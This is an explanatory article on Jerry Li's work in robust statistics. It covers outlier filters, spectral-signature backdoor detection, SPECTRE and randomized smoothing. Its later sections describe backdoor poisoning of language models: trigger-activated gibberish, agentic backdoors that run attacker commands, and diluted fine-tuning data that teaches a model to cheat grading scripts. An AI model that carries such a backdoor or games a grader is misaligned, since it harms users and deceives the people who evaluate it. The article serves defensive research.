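# Jerry Li's work on robust statistics, backdoor detection, certified robustness and the ETHICS dataset

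## Who is Jerry Li, and what problem in robust statistics did he help solve?

Jerry Li is a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He works on learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from data. Much of his research is in robust statistics, which develops methods for drawing sound conclusions from a dataset when some entries are wrong and nobody knows which. In 2026 he and five co-authors received the Gödel Prize, an annual award for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science, for showing that a computer can do this quickly and accurately when each data point consists of a great many numbers. Machine-learning models train on such data, often from sources their developers do not control, so the same techniques also defend against people who tamper with training data.

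Li earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Washington in 2013 and his doctorate at MIT in 2018, according to the University of Washington's profile *Jerry Li*. Ankur Moitra, one of the five co-authors, supervised his doctorate. On his home page, Li lists a fellowship in autumn 2018 at the Simons Institute, a research centre for the theory of computing, then a job as principal research scientist at Microsoft Research, and now an associate professorship at the University of Washington. Besides his work on robustness, he has published many papers on quantum information.

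An adversary can attack a machine-learning model before training by adding or altering examples in the dataset to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. After training, an adversary can slightly change an input so that the model misclassifies it. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The prize-winning paper deals with corrupted training data.

### The contamination model

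The statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber studied the problem in the 1960s. They wanted to estimate simple quantities, such as an average, from a sample that contained a few bad measurements.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016), the paper that later won the prize, studies a hard version of the problem. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects every point in a sample from an unknown distribution. He deletes a fraction ε of the points (the corruption fraction) and replaces them with any points he likes. The algorithm must estimate the original distribution from the resulting set. Points that do not come from that distribution are called outliers. Huber's adversary was weaker because he could only add points and had to choose them without seeing the sample. The adversary in the 2016 paper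 can also bias the remaining genuine points by choosing which ones to delete.

Two limits hold for any algorithm in this setting. First, more data does not drive the error to zero, because the adversary corrupts the same share of a larger sample. For Gaussian data, an error of order ε always remains. Second, some assumption about the clean data is necessary. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), from a graduate course that Li taught, explains that if the clean data could have any structure, nobody could distinguish a corrupted dataset from an untouched one.

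### Why the earlier estimators failed

In one dimension the problem is easy. A single extreme value can move the mean any distance but hardly affects the median. An adversary who replaces 10% of a large sample from a bell curve can shift the median by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The problem becomes harder when each point has many coordinates. If a statistician takes the median of each of d coordinates separately, each median may be off by about ε, and these errors combine to a distance of about ε√d. With 1,000 coordinates, √d is 31.6, which can make an otherwise tolerable error too large for the estimate to be useful. Discarding points far from the centre does no better. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025), from the same course, shows that a typical point from a standard Gaussian already lies about √d from the mean, so any cut-off that keeps the clean points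 also keeps outliers at that distance, which together can shift the mean by ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same weakness.

Tukey had proposed an estimator, the Tukey median, whose error on Gaussian data is of order ε in any number of dimensions. It scores each candidate centre by the smallest share of the data that falls on one side of any straight cut through that point, and picks the point with the highest score. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the best algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues could cite take time exponential in the number of dimensions. Li's doctoral thesis, *Principled Approaches to Robust Machine Learning and Beyond* (2018), quotes near the start a 1997 retrospective in which Huber complained that the methods with good proofs seemed unusable on "medium sized regression problems", by which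 he meant a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### How the filter works

The solution works because a small group of outliers can move the mean of a large dataset only if the group sits far out on one side, which also spreads the data out in that direction. Someone who doesn't know the true mean can't see that the mean has shifted, but they can measure the spread.

In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, a typical point lies about 31.6 from the centre. Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of a dataset drawn from this Gaussian with copies of one point at that distance. The copies don't stand out by their distance from the centre, but they pull the mean towards themselves by 0.1 × 31.6 = 3.16. A search for duplicates would find them, but adding a little noise to each copy would defeat the search and barely change the shift.

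The algorithm first centres the data by subtracting the mean from every point. It then runs singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation that ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data varies along them, and takes the top direction. Here that is the line from the centre to the planted point. Clean data would have variance 1 along this line. The corrupted data has variance of about 91, made up of 0.9 × 1 from the ordinary spread of the clean points and 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 from the gap between the two groups. A clean sample could not plausibly have a variance that large, so the algorithm continues.

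Next it gives each point an outlier score, which is the squared length of the centred point's projection onto the top direction. The corrupted mean lies 3.16 along the line, so each planted copy is 28.5 away from it and scores about 810. A clean point scores about 11 on average, 1 for its own variance and 10 because the mean has moved. The outliers therefore contribute 0.1 × 810 = 81 to the dataset's average score of 91, and the clean points contribute the other 10. If the algorithm removes points with probability proportional to their scores, it removes about eight outliers for each clean point. Then it recomputes the mean and the top direction and repeats. This loop, called the filter, runs until the data no longer varies too much in any direction, and then returns the mean of the remaining points.

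One round of filtering is enough when the outliers are identical copies. University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) presents a version of the filter that, instead of deleting points at random, reduces each point's weight by a fraction equal to its score divided by the largest score. The copies all have the largest score, so they lose all their weight, while the clean points lose about 1.4% of theirs. An adversary could force the filter to run for many rounds by scattering the outliers over many perpendicular directions, because it handles one direction per round.

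The filter never discards more than a share ε of clean data, whatever the adversary does. The proof in those notes shows that as long as the variance in the top direction exceeds a fixed threshold, the clean points hold less than half of the total score, so each round removes more weight from outliers than from clean points. The outliers start with only a share ε of the weight, which limits how much clean weight can be removed. The proof needs ε to be below about 13%, because beyond that the clean points' share of the score can exceed one half.

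The same arithmetic explains how accurate the estimate is. If a share ε of the points shifts the mean by a distance s, those points must lie about s/ε from the centre on average, and they add roughly ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. Once the filter has reduced the variance below a constant, s can be no larger than a constant times √ε, because the remaining outliers are too close to the centre to shift the mean further.

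### What the papers prove

For a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the mean to within O(ε√log(1/ε)) regardless of the number of dimensions, where O(·) hides a constant factor. This is better than √ε because Gaussian data has a known variance and thin tails, so the filter can detect a much smaller stretch. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance (the matrix of variances and correlations), the algorithm returns a Gaussian within O(ε log^{3/2}(1/ε)) of the true one in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It needs roughly d²/ε² data points, which is close to the minimum even for clean data. The paper also covers some mixtures of simpler distributions, with weaker bounds, and gives a second algorithm that finds weights for the points by convex optimisation.

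Real data is rarely Gaussian. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) assumed only that the clean data has variance at most σ² in every direction, and proved that the filter finds the mean to within O(σ√ε). Up to the constant, no algorithm can do better under that assumption. This guarantee is considerably weaker than the one for Gaussian data, since √ε is ten times as large as ε when ε = 1%.

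Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala reached a similar result independently and at the same time. Their algorithm for the mean works for a wider range of distributions, but its error grows slowly with the dimension d, by a factor of √log d. Li and his co-authors have since credited the two papers with the first efficient robust estimators for the mean and covariance.

In the 2017 paper, the researchers reported that a direct implementation of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, because the thresholds from the proofs were too conservative. They retuned the thresholds so that the filter discarded roughly a fraction ε of the points. In simulations with 10% outliers and between 100 and 400 dimensions, the filter's error was then almost the same as that of averaging only the clean points, while the error of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew with the dimension.

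They also tried it on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In an earlier study, plotting this data along its two main directions of variation had produced a recognisable map of Europe. A small number of planted points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. The filter also discarded some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset. The researchers considered this reasonable, since such points are unusual in a mostly Western European sample. But wherever the filter is used on data about people, it may discard members of small genuine groups, because they can score as high as planted points.

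The Gödel Prize went to the 2019 journal version of the original paper. The award committee credited it with polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension, and wrote that it "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is algorithmically possible" in the field (EATCS, *The 2026 Gödel Prize*, 2026). Li told the Allen School (2026), the university's computer science school, that the algorithms known before were either intractable or "gave useless error guarantees in high dimensions".

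### From averages to trained models

Mean estimation is relevant to training a classifier because training consists largely of computing means. For each training example, the gradient is a vector that records how the error on that example would change with each of the model's parameters. Ordinary training averages these gradients and uses the result to update the parameters, so outliers that distort the average also distort the model.

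*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) turned this observation into a wrapper for existing training methods. It trains a model on all the data, then computes each example's gradient at the trained parameters. It centres the gradients, finds their top direction and gives each example an outlier score as above. It then removes the examples with high scores and retrains, repeating the process until the filter removes nothing more. The researchers had considered filtering at every training step, but most of the filtering steps removed nothing, and each took more computation than a training step.

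The guarantee carries over too. Suppose the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters, and there are enough clean examples for their average gradient to be close to the true one. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever ends at parameters where the true average gradient has length at most O(σ√ε), plus the underlying training method's own error. The bound contains no factor for the dimension. A short average gradient means that no small change to the parameters would improve the model much. When the error function is convex, with a single valley, the model is then close to the best available. A neural network's error function is not convex, so the theorem does not rule out Sever ending at parameters that are much worse than the best.

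The first test on real data used a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, each represented by 5,116 numbers. The researchers ran an existing data-poisoning attack with many different settings and reported the worst result for each defence. The alternatives to Sever included dropping the examples with the largest error, dropping those with the largest gradients, and doing nothing. With 1% outliers, or about 40 emails, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives. The error was 3% without an attack, so the poisoning more than doubled it even with Sever.

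With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The average was much lower, and the error never passed 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. It was higher on the other six because the model at first classified some of the planted emails correctly. When a model of this type classifies an example correctly by a wide enough margin, the example's gradient is zero, so the filter can't detect it. Once the filter had removed other outliers and the model had been retrained, the model misclassified the hidden emails, which gave them large gradients and large scores, but the experiment allowed only two rounds of filtering. A third round reduced the error on all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

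The researchers made that repair after seeing the failure. The theorem covers a filter that runs until the variance is small, but the tested version removed a fixed share of the data for a fixed number of rounds. A defender who does not know the attack has no sure way to choose the number of rounds.

The other test was a regression model that predicts the biological activity of candidate drugs from 410 features. With 10% outliers, which the researchers designed to fool the alternative defences, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, slightly below the best alternative's 1.51. The worst alternative's error was 2.33, and the error on clean data was 1.23. Under these attacks, most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they mainly threw out good data, which gave the outliers more influence.

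Sever acknowledges that its most important assumption is bounded covariance. This held well enough in the paper's datasets, but in practice data often varies a great deal in a few directions for innocent reasons, which makes filtering by unusual variance harder.

### Li's case for robust statistics

In his thesis, Li argues that the need for robustness is close to universal. Bad data can get in because a model is too simple for the world, because someone merged datasets from different populations, or because someone wants the algorithm to fail. The last possibility worries him most because people use these algorithms for "increasingly important and sensitive applications". For example, search engines and recommender systems learn from what the public types into them, so a small group of users can try to steer the results. He also describes backdoors as particularly hard to root out. In a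 backdoor attack, someone plants behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

Li wants algorithms that are provably robust, don't take exponential time, and have error that doesn't grow with the dimension. On the page for his 2019 course, *Robustness in Machine Learning (CSE 599-M)*, he writes that the aim is "theoretically sound algorithms" that also work in practice, but admits that "we will often fall short of this task". The course treated corrupted training data, adversarial examples and privacy as parts of one subject.

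By 2025 the first of these had grown enough to fill its own course. University of Washington's *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025) opens with almost word for word the same rationale as the 2019 page: machine learning is moving into more sensitive tasks and onto noisier data, so its algorithms should withstand worst-case noise. The American Statistical Association's *Jerry Li* (2025) lists a talk by Li that August, "A decade of algorithmic robust statistics", at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference of statisticians.

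The first lecture in the University of Washington course notes begins by saying that robustness "can mean a million things to a million people", and no single notion of corruption suits every problem. Assuming more structure in the clean data lets one recover more after an attack, but the result then covers fewer real situations. Li leaves the choice of assumptions to people who know the data.

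## Can robust statistics find backdoors in a neural network's training data?

Robust statistics can find a backdoor when the planted examples make up a few per cent of a class and leave a strong enough trace inside the trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) discovered this trace and named it the spectral signature in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Later researchers found many backdoors whose trace is too weak for the method to detect, and some recent attacks on language models poison a far smaller share of the data.

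### How the attack and the defence work

The adversary in the 2018 paper can change the training data and knows the network's design and training method, but the user does the training. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The adversary might put a small mark, called the trigger, on some pictures of aeroplanes, label them "bird" and add them to the dataset. The trigger can be a single pixel. If the attack works, the trained network classifies ordinary pictures as well as it would have without the attack, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal it. But the network classifies most aeroplanes that carry the trigger as birds.

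To defend against this, the user first trains a network on all the data, including the planted images. For every image with a given label, the user records the learned representation, the vector that one of the network's later layers computes. Much as in one round of the filter, the user then centres these vectors, finds their top direction and gives each image an outlier score. The user removes the highest-scoring share 1.5ε of the class, where ε is an upper limit on the share that the adversary could have planted. The extra 0.5ε allows for clean images that score high. Since the user doesn't know which class the adversary chose, they repeat the removal for every class, then retrain the network from scratch. Guarding against 500 planted images in a class of 5,000 means removing about 750 good images from each clean class.

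The same calculation fails on raw pixels because photographs of birds differ in so many ways that a small mark adds almost nothing to the variance. But the planted pictures show aeroplanes labelled "bird", so the mark is the best clue to their label, and training strengthens the network's response to it. By the later layers, the network's representations of the marked images are far from those of real birds.

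Tran and colleagues compared the representations of 5,000 clean images with those of 500 planted ones. Projecting the representations onto the top direction separated the two groups clearly. Simpler measures did not separate them, even in the later layers. The lengths of the representations overlapped substantially, and so did their projections onto a random direction.

They also tried earlier robust training methods, including Sever, but these did not reliably detect the planted images. Those methods target attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, which a backdoor does not do. Sever also scores images by their gradients. A network that has learned the backdoor already predicts the planted images' training labels, so their gradients are probably too small to stand out.

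### A condition that guarantees detection

Tran and colleagues proved that the top direction separates the two groups if their means are far enough apart. Let μ_D be the mean representation of the clean images in a class and μ_W that of the planted ones. Suppose that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and that the planted images make up a share ε of the class, with ε below one half. Lemma 3.1 in the paper guarantees detection if

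‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Detection here means that there is a cut-off distance from the mean of the whole class, measured along the top direction, such that less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the planted images lie within it.

The core of the proof is a short calculation. Write g for the distance between the two means. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between them, at distance εg from the clean mean and (1 − ε)g from the planted one. Along this line, the gap adds a variance of

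(1 − ε) × (εg)² + ε × ((1 − ε)g)² = ε(1 − ε)g²

to whatever spread the groups have internally. If the added variance is much larger than σ², a direction that misses the gap cannot have the greatest variance, so the top direction must run close to the line between the means. Under the lemma's condition, at least two-thirds of the squared gap remains after projection onto the top direction. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the overlap, because at most a share ε of either group can lie further than σ/√ε from its own mean in any given direction. The researchers describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, and their version for a finite sample uses 10.

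The condition can be checked on a real attack using the paper's measurements, though the paper does not include this calculation. When the researchers added marked aeroplanes to the bird class, the mean representation moved by 6.194. Assuming 5,000 clean and 500 planted images, ε is 1/11, so the gap is 11 × 6.194 ≈ 68.1 and its square is about 4,640. The largest singular value of the clean birds' centred representations was 1,194, so the variance is 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285. The lemma therefore requires a squared gap of at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800, which is about four times the actual figure. The marked cars labelled as cats also fall short, with a squared gap of about 6,520 against a threshold of about 13,650.

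Detection still worked, which was possible because the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's main experiments, no attack on the bird class left more than seven of its 500 planted images after the removal step. The gap added a variance of about 384 along its own direction, more than the 285 in the clean birds' top direction, so the planted images created a new top direction and moved the old ones down a place. Before the attack, the two largest singular values were 1,194 and 1,116. Afterwards the largest was 1,613, and the next two were 1,207 and 1,130, almost the same as the original pair.

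### Results on images, and the reviewers' objections

Tran and colleagues ran 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and then with 500 planted images. In 20 of the 36 runs, the removal step removed every planted image. In the worst run, an attack on the bird class at 5% poison, it missed 57 of the 250. After retraining, the network still classified only 2.0% of the marked test images as birds, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data did so for 1.2%, so the 57 remaining images were evidently too few to install the backdoor. Across all runs, the attack's success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

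More planted images tended to escape removal when the network had learned the backdoor poorly. This fits the explanation of the signature, since a network that responds weakly to the mark will not move the marked images far from the others.

The four NIPS reviewers of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) liked the idea but found the experiments limited. They worried that the method might mistake distinct groups within a class such as "mammals" for poisoned data. They objected that the paper used only one dataset and one type of network, and didn't test attacks designed to get around the defence. One also asked whether singular value decomposition would require too much computation at large scale.

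The published paper addresses some of this. The researchers merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and ran attacks in both directions between pets and cars. No more than six planted images remained after filtering in any run, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.3% or less. The method therefore tolerates some variety within a class, but cats and dogs are fairly similar, and one reviewer remained unconvinced that it would work on classes with sharply separate groups. The researchers also repeated the attacks on VGG, a different type of image network, with similar results. They did not add a second dataset or test an adversary who knew about the defence.

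### When the top direction is the wrong one

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) reran the 2018 method on images of marked trucks labelled as deer. With 500 planted images, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed (89.0% before and 88.0% after). With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4% because the method removed real images of deer. Tran and colleagues had much better results with 250 images, though they used other pairs of classes.

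Hayase and colleagues attribute this to clean representations varying far more in some directions than in others. The planted images may differ from the clean ones in a direction where the clean data hardly varies. The two groups are then easy to tell apart in that direction, but the gap between them adds too little variance to make it the direction of greatest variance. The algorithm instead scores the images along another direction and removes clean images that are merely unusual.

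Their defence, SPECTRE, corrects for this with the robust estimator that Li and his co-authors published in 2017. SPECTRE uses it to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data, then rescales all the data so that the clean part has about the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. An ordinary estimate of the covariance works less well because the planted images distort it. In a test with 125 planted images, SPECTRE caught none without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary estimate, and 124 with whitening based on the robust estimate.

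Each representation has 4,096 coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 class has only about 5,000 images, far fewer than the robust estimator needs. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto fewer directions. No fixed number of directions suited every attack, so the algorithm tries many numbers and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score.

SPECTRE also uses a different outlier score, a variant of one that Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, had devised. The usual score depends on one direction, so it can miss outliers scattered over several. The length of a vector counts all directions equally, so ordinary variation can hide a group of outliers that share one direction. The quantum entropy score is a compromise. For a centred point x and a dataset with covariance matrix Σ, it equals

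xᵀUx, where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

Here exp is the matrix exponential and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is a weighted sum of the point's squared projections onto all the main directions of variation. The weights sum to 1 and grow exponentially with the variance in each direction. When α = 0, the score is the squared length divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, it approaches the usual outlier score. In SPECTRE's tests with 500 planted images, 118 remained when Hayase and colleagues used only the top direction after whitening, and none remained with α = 4.

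Dong and colleagues wanted the score mainly for speed, because the filter handles only one direction per round. By handling many directions at once, they estimated the mean just as accurately, up to a constant factor, in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. They also showed how to approximate the scores that quickly, which partly answers the reviewer who asked about computation time.

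In its main tests, SPECTRE reduced the success rate of every attack that used mislabelled images to 0.4% or less. But those tests all used CIFAR-10, and an independent comparison was less favourable.

### Is a backdoor different from an ordinary feature?

That comparison comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry. The researchers question whether planted images are outliers at all. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another picture then made a network trained on this collection more likely to classify it as "cat". But a collection that happened to contain many cats in hats would have the same effect, and nothing in the data would distinguish the two cases. Ordinary ImageNet even contains a backdoor that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball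 to a picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Robust mean estimation also needs such an assumption, but there it can be precise, for example that the clean data is Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of clean photographs. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that clean and planted examples separate in the learned representation, and attackers who know this have since designed backdoors that avoid the separation.

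Khaddaj and colleagues compared defences by measuring how often a network still classified marked images correctly after each one. Spectral signatures raised this from 41.9% to 85.6% on one attack, but only from 10.7% to 13.3% on another. SPECTRE did worse than spectral signatures on all six attacks where the researchers tried both. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that one more example of it changes the model's output more than one more example of any other feature would. It reached 83% to 85% on all eight attacks. To measure feature strength, however, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack, which is not feasible for a large model.

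*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an adversary who trains the model can deliver one that looks exactly like an honestly trained model, yet misclassifies almost any input after a slight change. Finding the right change requires a secret key. Checking that the adversary followed the agreed training procedure doesn't help, because the backdoor can enter through the random numbers used in training. These results rule out a general test for backdoors in models that someone else has trained. They don't contradict the 2018 paper, in which the user does the training.

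### Language models and very small amounts of poison

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for computer code. The planted examples taught a model to give a fixed false summary of any program that contained the trigger. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

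Researchers who use the method on code usually score examples along the top ten directions. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations and found one that beat the usual settings in six of nine attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack's success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.3% with the best ones. But no configuration worked in every scenario. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, using ten or more directions cut the attack's success rate to 10.8% on average, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better, so a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has no good way to choose how many to use. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, one of three attacks still had a 100% success rate even with the tuned settings.

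Attackers may need to poison far less than 1% of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor in every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

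Such small shares are a serious problem for spectral methods. The lemma's threshold, 6σ²/ε, rises as ε falls. With ε at 0.00016% and σ² unchanged, the threshold is about 57,000 times as high as in the bird example. The lemma's condition is stricter than detection needs, so the added variance, ε(1 − ε)g², is a better guide. For this to equal σ², the clean and planted means would have to be about 790σ apart, compared with about 4σ in the bird example. A defender could raise ε by examining a small part of the data where the poison is concentrated, but text from the web doesn't come sorted into classes, and the defender would have to know where to look.

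The finding also shows how backdoors differ from the corruption that the filter was built for. In mean estimation, outliers can do less damage after filtering when they make up a smaller share of the data. A few hundred documents among billions of words barely change any average, but the model still learns the backdoor from them.

*GradSentry* (2026) presents a defence for fine-tuning and similarly criticises earlier data filters for relying on comparisons between many examples, which become difficult when clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. GradSentry instead scores each example using its own gradient, though it still needs all the scores to choose a cut-off.

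Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a backdoor can survive it. The models, which had up to 4 billion parameters, first trained on poisoned text and then on clean data that taught them to run commands on a user's computer. When 0.1% of the initial text was poisoned, attacks on the largest model succeeded in about 92% of tests with the trigger present. Some attacks still worked at 0.0005%. However, a test counted as a success if any one of 32 sampled responses contained the attacker's command, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). The risk in a single run may therefore be much lower.

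Checking a dataset on its own can also give false reassurance. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. The model then gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, close to its rate before this training. When the researchers mixed the same kind of examples with four times as many clean ones that had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%. They suggest that the clean examples raised the rate by tying the bad behaviour to the prompt instead of the task. A developer who vets each dataset separately could therefore approve one that does harm only after mixing.

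## What can be proved about a classifier whose inputs are altered?

For many images, a computer can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing makes this possible for large neural networks, and Li and his co-authors improved it in 2019 and 2020. But a smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and the proofs cover much smaller changes than many real attackers could make.

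To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. He then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The resulting image can look identical to the original and still receive the wrong label.

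The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the network their correct labels. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that when such a defence holds up, this shows only that a particular attack failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Before randomized smoothing, certified defences required analysing the network's inner layers, and none worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

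### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's inner layers. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label the network gives most often. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The certificate measures a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The noise is far larger. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a norm of about 194. Noisy copies of the original image are therefore hard to tell apart from noisy copies of the slightly altered one, so the vote cannot change much.

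Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

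Salman, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that a change of length r can move Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most r/σ. In the example, the two labels' values start at 1.28 and −1.28, and each can move by at most 2 per unit of length, so they cannot meet until the change is 0.64 long.

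Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. A network that separates the labels with a flat boundary at distance R from the input would produce the same probabilities, and a change slightly longer than R could alter its answer.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

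Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which hides more of the picture. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5.

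### Training for a larger radius

The certificate holds for any network, but the radius is large only if the network recognises noisy images reliably. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, while Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. For each training image, they searched for a small change that lowered the right label's average probability over several noisy copies. They then added the same noise to the altered image and trained the network to label the results correctly. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network itself, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

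The attacker tries to raise the loss, which is usually minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability. To attack the smoothed classifier, the attacker must average the probabilities over the noise before taking the logarithm. Suppose the right label has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy of the input and 0.1 on another. The average is 0.5, so the correct loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Taking the logarithms before averaging gives 1.20.

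An attacker who uses the wrong order wastes effort on copies that the network already misclassifies. Suppose he can either lower the 0.1 to 0.01 or lower the 0.9 to 0.4:

| Probabilities | Average | Logarithm after averaging (correct) | Logarithm before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (start) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

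Lowering the 0.9 damages the smoothed classifier far more than lowering the 0.1, which barely changes the average. The correct loss favours lowering the 0.9. Cohen and colleagues had tried the attack with the other loss, which favours lowering the 0.1, and found it ineffective.

On ImageNet, however, Salman and colleagues used only one noisy copy of each image during training. With one copy there is nothing to average, so the two losses are equal, and whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging cannot explain the ImageNet gains. On CIFAR-10 they used up to eight copies, and more copies tended to give higher certified accuracy.

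Nothing guarantees that this training will produce a robust classifier, and the paper calls it "still ultimately a heuristic". The researchers prove robustness afterwards by applying Cohen and colleagues' procedure to the trained network. If the training had worked badly, the certified radii would have been small but still valid.

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet test pictures from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 63%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell slightly, from 67% to 65% for the best ImageNet model at radius 0.5 and from 44% to 42% for the best at radius 2.0. Training an ImageNet model took between two and six days on four graphics processors, with the adversarial version at the slower end.

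### Matching the noise to the attack

An adversary might change a few pixels a lot or every pixel a little, and different norms are used to limit these changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Changing 1,000 values by 0.01 each gives an ℓ1 norm of 10, an ℓ2 norm of 0.32 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan, Li and colleagues worked out which noise suits which norm. The simplest case is noise spread evenly over a shape centred on the image. When the adversary alters the image, the shape moves with it, and a label's probability can change by at most the share of the shape that no longer overlaps its old position. The best shape is therefore the one that loses the least overlap under the worst change the adversary is allowed to make.

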